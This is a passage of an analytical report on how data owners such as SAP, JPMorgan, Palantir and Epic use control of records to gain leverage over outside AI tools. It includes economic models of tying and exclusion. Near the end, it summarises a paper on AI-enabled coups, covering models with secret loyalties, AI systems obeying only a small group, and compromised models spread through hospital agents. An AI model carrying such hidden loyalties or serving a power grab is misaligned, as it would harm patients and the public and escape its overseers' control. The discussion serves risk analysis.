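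In October 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let Celonis pursue its claim that SAP monopolised access to the data in its ERP software, but dismissed a claim of illegal tying, Reuters (2025) reported. SAP denies wrongdoing. The judge tested only whether the allegations were plausible, but he accepted a market consisting of access to data in one supplier's software. On that reasoning, a hospital AI start-up could argue that Epic monopolises access to data in Epic's systems, whatever Epic's share of hospitals. Albertson, Ensign and Ostrau, in *Cracks in the Data Door*, expect the ruling to encourage similar claims against other companies that hold customers' data. Courts are often wary of markets limited to one company's products, though, and another judge doesn't have to follow Chhabria.

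European authorities have given Celonis's side less support. In July 2026 the European Commission made SAP's promises on maintenance and support legally binding, but these cover only ERP systems that customers run themselves (Netzwoche, *EU verpflichtet SAP zu flexibleren Supportregeln*, 2026). They make it easier to hire a rival support company and remove the fees SAP charged customers who returned (Hale, *SAP sides with customers by making it easier to switch*, 2026), but they don't settle the dispute over extracting data. In the same month, Germany's competition authority decided not to open an abuse case after looking at complaints about data access (Dow Jones, *Bundeskartellamt sieht von Missbrauchsverfahren gegen SAP ab*, 2026), which counts somewhat in SAP's favour.

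### JPMorgan and the data aggregators

Budgeting and payment apps need access to their users' bank accounts, and most get it through data aggregators such as Plaid, which connect thousands of apps to banks. Aggregators used to collect much of this data by logging in with customers' passwords, much as some AI agents now operate health records through the screen. PNC Bank sued Plaid in 2020, alleging that it had copied the bank's login page, and the two later settled with a data-sharing agreement.

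In October 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule requiring banks to share account data with third parties, without charge, when a customer asked. Banks sued within hours. Under the Trump administration, the CFPB asked the court to strike down its own rule, and the judge allowed a fintech trade group to defend it instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access*. With the rule in doubt, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, announced in 2025 that it would charge aggregators for customer data.

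In September 2025, Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan for access to its customers' data. By November, JPMorgan had contracts with Plaid, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, which together accounted for more than 95% of the requests for that data. The aggregators bargained the prices down, according to EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan's 'open banking' fees are playing out*.

CNBC's best-known estimate, that Plaid could pay JPMorgan up to $300 million a year, is probably too high. American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data* reports, citing people familiar with the deal, that the fees were fractions of a cent per request. JPMorgan received 1.89 billion requests in June 2025, or about 22.7 billion a year at that rate. Even at a full cent each, all the aggregators together would pay about $227 million. The CNBC figure may reflect JPMorgan's opening price rather than the final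 one.

Plaid said it wouldn't pass the fees on to its 7,000 clients, so the apps, including any that use AI, had little immediate reason to change. The fees might matter more for AI agents because they rise with the volume of data, and an agent that checks an account every hour makes far more requests than a person who opens an app twice a week. There seems to be no evidence yet that the fees have changed which AI tools bank customers use.

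After the CFPB decided to rewrite its rule, JPMorgan's fees became a central issue in the comments that banks and fintech companies sent in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Data Fees Take Center Stage in Open Banking Battle* (2025). The existing contracts may influence the result. One expert told Bloomberg Government that the regulator would find it hard to ban fees again once banks were already collecting them.

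### Palantir and the NHS

Palantir, an American data analytics company, runs the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects data from separate organisations in England's National Health Service. Hospitals keep their own records systems. A consortium led by Palantir won the £330 million contract in November 2023.

NHS England's *Contract explainer* says the contract avoids lock-in through limits on the supplier, a seven-year maximum term, exit planning, and technical standards meant to make services movable. A government statement quoted in Digital Health News' *FDP ‘here to stay’ says Patel as Palantir contract faces review* says the data stay under NHS control, not the supplier's. On paper these protections are better than most hospitals get from a records vendor, and the NHS wrote them into the contract before it depended on the platform.

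People disagree about what the NHS would keep if it left the platform. A Liberal Democrat MP told TechRadar that the subscription leaves behind "no software, no improvements and no intellectual property". A minister said in a written answer published by UK Parliament that the contract gives the NHS intellectual property rights in products or components that it builds. Both could be largely right if the NHS owns the tools it has built but not the platform they run on. A hospital might then own a tool for scheduling operations and still have to rebuild it on another supplier's software.

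In 2026 the government considered using a break clause to end Palantir's NHS contract early. Palantir's UK head, Louis Mosley, said this would "harm patient care", according to Digital Health News' *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, the NHS already depends heavily on the platform despite the contract's exit terms. Ministers said they would decide later in the year whether to extend the contract, before a review point in February 2027, according to Pulse's *Government will ‘decide later this year’ whether to end Palantir NHS contract*.

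Opponents of Palantir's NHS contract have mostly objected to the company's reputation and its handling of sensitive data. Palantir sells AI software, so it could favour its own tools on the platform, but there seems to be no published evidence that it has done so or that this has changed which AI the NHS uses.

### Is the integrator or the model supplier easier to replace?

The US Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic involves a model supplier rather than a company that joins records. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

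A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court had already found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

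The Pentagon was willing to shut out a leading model supplier over a disagreement about terms, while British ministers spent much of 2026 deciding whether they could drop Palantir. This suggests that an integrator like Palantir is harder to replace than a model supplier, and there is a good technical reason for that. An institution can usually switch models after some retesting, as Epic could with its language models. Replacing the integrator means rebuilding the connections to every source of data, along with whatever staff have built on top of them.

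The comparison is rough, however. The Pentagon's decision shows that it was willing to lose Claude, but not how much the loss hurt it. The NHS may still decide to leave Palantir. And a model supplier can have power even over a customer that can replace it, since the Pentagon acted partly because it feared what Anthropic could do to a model already in use.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Slack | SAP | JPMorgan | Palantir and the NHS |
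|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to the owner | Other messaging services, but old messages are in Slack | Other ERP suppliers, at a high cost of moving | Many banks, but only JPMorgan holds its customers' accounts | Several at the start, fewer once the platform is in use |
| Regulator | No access rule like the one for health records | Competition authorities and courts | CFPB, which retreated from its ban on fees | The government is the buyer and sets the terms |
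| Bargaining power | Weak for Glean, stronger for Anthropic | Celonis won a truce by suing | Aggregators won lower prices | Strong before signing, weaker afterwards |
| Owner sells rival AI or analytics | Yes | Yes | Competes with some of the apps | Yes, but no evidence of exclusion |
| Effect on outside tools | Worse, but still available | Extraction tool protected during the case | New fees | No published evidence |

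JPMorgan's fees show that an owner doesn't need a rival AI product to use its leverage. JPMorgan simply wanted to be paid for access, and it got its chance when the regulator stopped defending the ban on fees. The information-blocking rules still apply in American hospitals, but the write-back changes that ONC postponed in October 2026 would have given outside tools there stronger protection.

Bargaining power seems to explain more of the differences than the number of alternatives does. Plaid could negotiate with JPMorgan because millions of the bank's customers used apps that depended on Plaid and would have been angry if it were cut off. Celonis could afford to sue. Salesforce welcomed Anthropic's AI into Slack, while Glean had to rebuild its product around Slack's search. If records vendors behave the same way, large AI companies will probably get tolerable terms from Epic, and small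 start-ups that sell a single hospital tool will have to accept whatever it offers.

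## Would this leverage last, and could it become concentrated control over AI?

Small start-ups may have to accept whatever terms Epic offers, but Epic doesn't necessarily gain by offering them bad terms. Economists have debated for decades whether a company that dominates one product can profit by shutting rivals out of the market for products used with it.

### Why Epic might welcome better AI

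Scholars associated with the University of Chicago argued that such a company usually gains nothing, because it can collect only one monopoly profit. Whinston's *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1989) quotes an example from the legal scholar Richard Posner. A customer will pay up to $1 for a computation that takes one second of machine time and ten punch cards, which cost a cent each. The computer monopolist can charge 90 cents for the machine time and let the customer buy cards elsewhere. If it instead requires the customer to buy its cards at 10 cents each, the cards alone cost $1 and it has to give away the machine time. Either way, it earns 90 cents after paying for any cards it supplies.

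Farrell and Weiser (2003) apply the same reasoning to quality in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*. Suppose customers value a games console at $100 if many companies compete to write games for it, but at only $70 if the console maker writes them all. If the console maker takes over the games, it earns $20 per customer from them but loses $30 on each console, so it ends up $10 worse off per customer.

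A hospital should likewise be willing to pay more for a records system that runs excellent outside AI, and Epic can capture part of that value by charging more for its system. Epic's early partnerships with Abridge and Microsoft are consistent with this, since good AI scribes made its software more attractive before it had its own.

### Two sepsis models and an integration fee

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a vendor's integration fee for connecting an outside tool. A hospital is choosing between Epic's sepsis model, worth $300,000 a year to it, and a start-up's better model, worth $500,000. The start-up must charge at least $120,000 a year to cover the cost of serving the hospital. The hospital would also spend $40,000 a year in staff time connecting and retesting the start-up's model.

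| Per year | Epic's model at its own price | Epic's model in a bundle the hospital already has | Start-up's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the hospital | $300,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Price | $100,000 | No extra cost | $120,000 |
| Hospital's cost of connecting it | None | None | $40,000 |
| Left for the hospital, before any integration fee | $200,000 | $300,000 | $340,000 |

If Epic prices its model separately, the hospital will choose the start-up's better model only if Epic's fee is below $140,000 a year. If the hospital already has Epic's bundle, that threshold falls to $40,000. It doesn't matter whether Epic charges the fee to the start-up or the hospital, because the start-up has already cut its price as far as it can.

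These fees are plausible. Spread over the 10.5 million calls a year that a sepsis model might make, $140,000 is about 1.3 cents a call and $40,000 is about 0.4 cents, both within the range Medblocks gives for Epic's private interfaces.

But Epic might make less money by charging more than $140,000. If its own model costs $50,000 a year to run and sells for $100,000, Epic makes $50,000. If it let the start-up win and charged it $139,000, it would make $139,000. Shutting the start-up out would therefore cost Epic about $90,000 a year, which illustrates the Chicago argument.

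Even so, at a fee of $139,000 the start-up would just cover its running costs and have nothing left to repay the investors who funded the model. Farrell and Weiser note that this kind of hold-up particularly threatens independent developers. A vendor that lets in every good tool but takes nearly all the profit could still leave hospitals with fewer good tools in ten years.

### When shutting rivals out pays

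Carlton and Waldman (2005) write in *How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales* that the Chicago argument holds when customers use the two products in fixed proportions, can't use the second without the first, and make a single choice with no later consequences. At least two of these conditions don't hold for hospital AI.

The start-up's model also works at hospitals that don't use Epic, but it may need Epic's hospitals to survive. Suppose it earns $100,000 a year from each customer, has fixed costs of $40 million a year, and could win a tenth of the roughly 5,500 acute care hospitals. It would make a profit with 550 customers, but without the 43.7% of hospitals that use Epic, it would have about 310, earn $31 million and close. Whinston shows that a monopolist can profit from driving out a rival this way, because it then faces less competition for customers who want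 only the second product. Epic's gain would be less direct, since its AI runs inside its own records system. But hospitals on Oracle Health or MEDITECH would lose a good tool, and some might then find Epic more attractive.

Carlton and Waldman add a case in which customers buy upgrades and find it hard to switch suppliers. Whoever sells the first version will probably earn the profit on later ones, so a monopolist may push out a better rival early. Scribes and agents fit this case well, because they improve quickly and doctors get used to the one they have.

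Epic's strongest motive would be to protect the records system itself. Farrell and Weiser give the example of Netscape, whose web browser made Windows more useful in the 1990s. But developers could also have started writing programs for the browser instead of for Windows, so Microsoft set out to undermine Netscape. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) models how a monopolist can use tying to keep its position in a fast-changing industry. A rival that can't sell the add-on now may never earn enough to enter the main market later.

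Commure is following roughly this path in hospital records. It bought the scribe company Augmedix, and its main backer now wants it to become a major records vendor with a product called Athelas Air. According to Axios, it also partners with HCA, a hospital company that has historically used MEDITECH.

A new records vendor also needs independent AI companies, because otherwise it has to build both the records system and the AI. The US Department of Justice made a similar argument about General Electric, whose licences stopped hospitals from servicing other hospitals' medical imaging equipment. A new equipment maker that could not rely on those hospitals' technicians would have had to set up its own repair service.

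With so much money at stake, Epic might act against even a small threat. Suppose the hospital's records contract will bring Epic $20 million in future profit. Shutting out the start-up costs $90,000 a year, so a year of exclusion is profitable if it cuts the chance of losing the contract by more than 0.45 percentage points. A sepsis model hardly threatens the contract, but an agent that doctors use for most of their work might, because the hospital could keep the agent and change records systems with less disruption.

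Limits on fees can make exclusion more attractive, which is a problem for the information-blocking rules. Farrell and Weiser describe how AT&T allegedly kept competing telephones off its network. Regulators held down the price of local phone service, so AT&T had little profit to lose on that service and could profit from renting out its own phones. In the hospital example, suppose the rules hold Epic's fee to its costs. Epic then makes nothing when the start-up wins and $50,000 when its own model does, so it would gain by delaying the start-up or giving it an awkward place on the screen. Epic could try to recover the money by raising the price of the records system, but long contracts make that slow. A cap on fees therefore works best alongside a rule on the quality of access.

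A company can also use prices to exclude a rival, without refusing it anything. Carlton and Waldman call it a "virtual tie" when a monopolist cuts the price of the add-on towards zero and raises the price of the main product. Epic's AI bundle could be a virtual tie or an ordinary discount. Elhauge (2009), who criticizes courts' long reliance on the single-profit theory, would ask whether customers who refuse the bundle pay Epic more for its records system than they would if it had never offered the bundle. If they do, the discount works as a penalty for buying AI elsewhere. Epic's prices aren't public, so outsiders can't check.

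Carlton and Waldman recommend great caution about intervening, even where harm is possible in theory, because neither courts nor economists can reliably measure the costs and benefits. Their advice seems right for most single-purpose tools, which Epic has good reason to let in. It is less convincing for agents that could take over much of the daily work, because Epic has far more to lose by letting them in.

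### What could weaken Epic's position

AI has made software much cheaper to write, which could make it cheaper to leave a records vendor. hitdoc (2026), in *The Feed*, describes a test in which Josh Mandel, chief architect for health at Microsoft Research, gave a coding agent one patient's exported record. The agent reconstructed about 90% of the output of Epic's FHIR interface. This kind of export is a machine-readable file of all the electronic health information a customer's system holds on a patient, and Epic offers it to developers at no charge. The test covered only one patient, and the missing 10% could matter a lot if it included an allergy. Still, the result suggests that agents can work out much of a vendor's data format without the vendor's help.

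Converting data is only part of a migration. Union Health, a two-hospital system in Indiana, is moving from Oracle Health to Epic and plans to go live in January 2027. It has committed millions of dollars and more than two thirds of its 66-person IT team, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Union Health’s Epic switch*. If technical work made up a third of the cost of a migration and AI removed 90% of it, the total would fall by 30%. A $1.2 billion migration like Partners HealthCare's would still cost $840 million.

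Cheaper migration could even help Epic, since nearly all the hospitals leaving Oracle Health go there. It would weaken Epic only if its customers had somewhere better to go. Oracle is trying to provide that with a new records system designed around AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *A look at Epic and Oracle Health’s push to reinvent the EHR* describes a "coexistence strategy" that lets a hospital run the new system beside the old one while they share data. Scheinker and Hollingsworth propose that companies like Amazon and Google buy a small hospital system together and develop a new AI-based record there. (Hollingsworth works for a company called Recombinate Health, so he may have a commercial interest.)

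L.E.K. Consulting (2026) expects cheap coding to erode the advantage of having particular features, but thinks the advantages of data access, deep integration and distribution through the records system will last longer. If so, cheap coding may hurt start-ups more than Epic, because a start-up's only advantage is often a clever feature.

Agents that work through the screen limit what Epic can charge for a direct connection. If the sepsis start-up could run one for $60,000 a year per hospital, it wouldn't pay Epic more than that. Its model would then beat Epic's separately priced model, but would still lose to the bundle. According to Deans, Howard accepts that software working through the screen is useful in some circumstances. Epic's terms may still allow it to object to an agent that logs in.

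Patients can also connect their own records to AI products. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI market heats up* describes several launches in early 2026. On 7 January, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records. In March, Amazon opened its Health AI to all American customers, and it can consult patients' records through a national exchange. That month Microsoft also announced Copilot Health, which can use records from more than 50,000 American providers. Wachter lists Anthropic's Claude for Health as another product that goes directly to patients.

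These products threaten Epic's relationship with patients much more than its position in hospitals. A patient can ask ChatGPT about a blood test without opening MyChart, but she can't give the sepsis start-up a live feed from the ward. Amazon's tool doesn't add its conversations to the medical record, where her doctor would see them. One of Epic's main attractions is that neighbouring hospitals use it too, but that could matter less in the long run if patients carry their own records.

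Epic has responded with Emmie, an assistant for patients, and MyChart Central, a consumer hub. More than 195 million patients already use MyChart, according to Anthropic.

Hospitals are also building their own tools. Banner Health in Phoenix used Anthropic's Claude to build BannerWise, an internal AI platform for more than 55,000 employees in six states. A platform like this shifts some of a hospital's dependence from its records vendor to a model maker, which is probably easier to replace. Epic has responded with Agent Factory, which lets hospitals build their own tools but keeps them inside Epic's software. According to Fierce Healthcare, ECU Health used it to build an agent that summarises patient transfer requests, and Epic estimates that the agent saves 20 hours a week.

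HFMA's *Innovation and Disruption* predicts that full data sharing will displace many of Epic's products and leave the company as a utility-like store of records. But the article expected the government to push for full data sharing in 2026, and ONC has since put off its information-blocking changes. Kienan O'Brien of Redesign Health told Fierce Healthcare that one could argue that something similar will happen, but that Epic has countered it well by releasing features earlier and faster. Epic's customers seem to agree, since 80% of executives who called their organisation "Epic-first" expected that preference to grow over the next three to five years.

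Outside tools still beat Epic's in some areas, as technology leaders at HealthPartners, Penn Medicine and Seattle Children's explain in Bruce (2026), *What Epic still can’t replace*. Epic may also struggle to keep up its pace. Its president, Sumit Rana, long considered Faulkner's likely successor, announced in July 2026 that he was stepping down, and several other senior people have left. O'Brien doubts that these departures will change what hospitals buy.

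### What could strengthen it

AI agents could need Epic's cooperation much more often than earlier tools did. OpenAI's Epic plugin already involves several permissions, although it can only read data. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* explains that the hospital's Epic team has to request the app, enable it first in a test system and then in the live one, and confirm which interfaces and users have access. Each clinician signs in with a personal Epic account, and the plugin can't open charts that the clinician isn't allowed to see. Most of these steps protect patients, and the hospital controls many of them.

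An agent needs a working function for every step of a task it carries out. To arrange a patient's discharge, it might have to read the chart, write a summary, order medicines, book a follow-up appointment and message the patient. If Epic's software makes only four of these functions available to outsiders, staff have to do the fifth step by hand, whereas Epic's own agent can do all five. Withholding one function could therefore harm outside developers nearly as much as refusing them access altogether, and Epic could more easily defend it on safety grounds. Fees per call would also be a large expense for agents, and Deans reports that the November debate raised the question of who pays as their traffic grows.

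Defaults favour Epic too. Wachter compares the "Epic-first" habit to the 1980s, when buying from IBM was the safe choice for anyone worried about their job. IBM's dominance didn't survive the spread of personal computers, which suggests that such a default can end. Defaults inside the software could be even more powerful. If Epic's assistant opens with the chart and a competitor's is two menus away, many doctors will never try the competitor's.

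Epic's advantage could grow because each hospital that contributes data to Cosmos helps it train better models, which may then attract more hospitals. The size of this effect depends on how much the next million patients add to a database that already has more than 100 million. Epic is also moving into software for managing hospitals' finances and other resources, which O'Brien thinks will increase its data advantage. Epic's terms allow it to collect data on how outside products interact with its developer materials, from which it could learn which kinds of tools are becoming popular.

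### From hospital tools to AI in general

If Epic's leverage did last, it would mainly be market power over AI tools in American hospitals. A records vendor would need much more than hospital records to gain control over AI as a whole.

| Kind of power | What the vendor could do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Market power over hospital tools | Make competing tools dearer, slower or worse at hospitals that use its records system | Customers who can't easily leave, and regulators who don't stop it |
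| Influence over AI in health care | Shape the AI that patients, clinics, insurers and drug companies use | A hold over AI that doesn't depend on the hospital's record |
| Control over AI in general | Decide who can build or use the most capable models | Leading models of its own, or control of the compute behind them |

Epic is beginning to gain wider influence in health care. It sells software to insurers, and Emmie could become the AI that many patients ask first. But people can already take their questions to ChatGPT Health, imaging models work mainly from the scan, and most hospitals outside the United States use other vendors. To influence AI across health care, Epic would have to capture much of this activity. It is much further from controlling AI in general, because banks and armies don't need hospital records and Epic buys some of its AI from Microsoft and Anthropic.

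Most writing on AI and concentrated power is about companies other than records vendors. In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the largest technology companies are using AI to entrench their existing power, through their hold on data, computing infrastructure and widely used products. Much of this reasoning also applies to records vendors, because Epic too can put AI into software that its customers already rely on. But the report is mainly about cloud companies and model makers, and its argument doesn't depend on hospital records systems.

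*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, considers a more extreme danger: a small group using advanced AI to seize control of a country. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. AI developers could build secret loyalties into systems that governments then deploy, or a few insiders could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. The paper's main actors are AI developers, governments and armed forces, not records vendors.

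Secret loyalties in AI models are the risk most closely connected to hospital records, because a vendor whose agents work in thousands of hospitals could spread a compromised model widely. This could do terrible harm to patients and might help an attacker cause chaos, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone command of an army or a government. The Forethought paper recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Hospitals could sensibly do the same, but this would be harder if their records vendor made outside tools work badly.

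A company that already makes leading models and also holds records in many industries could more plausibly turn control of records into general control over AI. If it kept the records of offices, hospitals, banks and governments, and decided which agents could act on them, it could use the same leverage in all of them at once. Microsoft comes closer to this than Epic does, since it has its own AI assistant, supplies much of the world's office software and sells a leading medical scribe. But it would still need to control records that now belong to separate companies with their own interests.

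Epic seems unlikely to give up its part of the records infrastructure soon. Faulkner has turned down many offers to buy the company, according to Wachter, and has refused to take it public. Her successors may decide differently, and a sale to a leading AI company would give one owner both the largest group of American hospital customers and some of the most capable models. Competition authorities would have a strong reason to examine such a sale, because the buyer would control access that rival model makers need.
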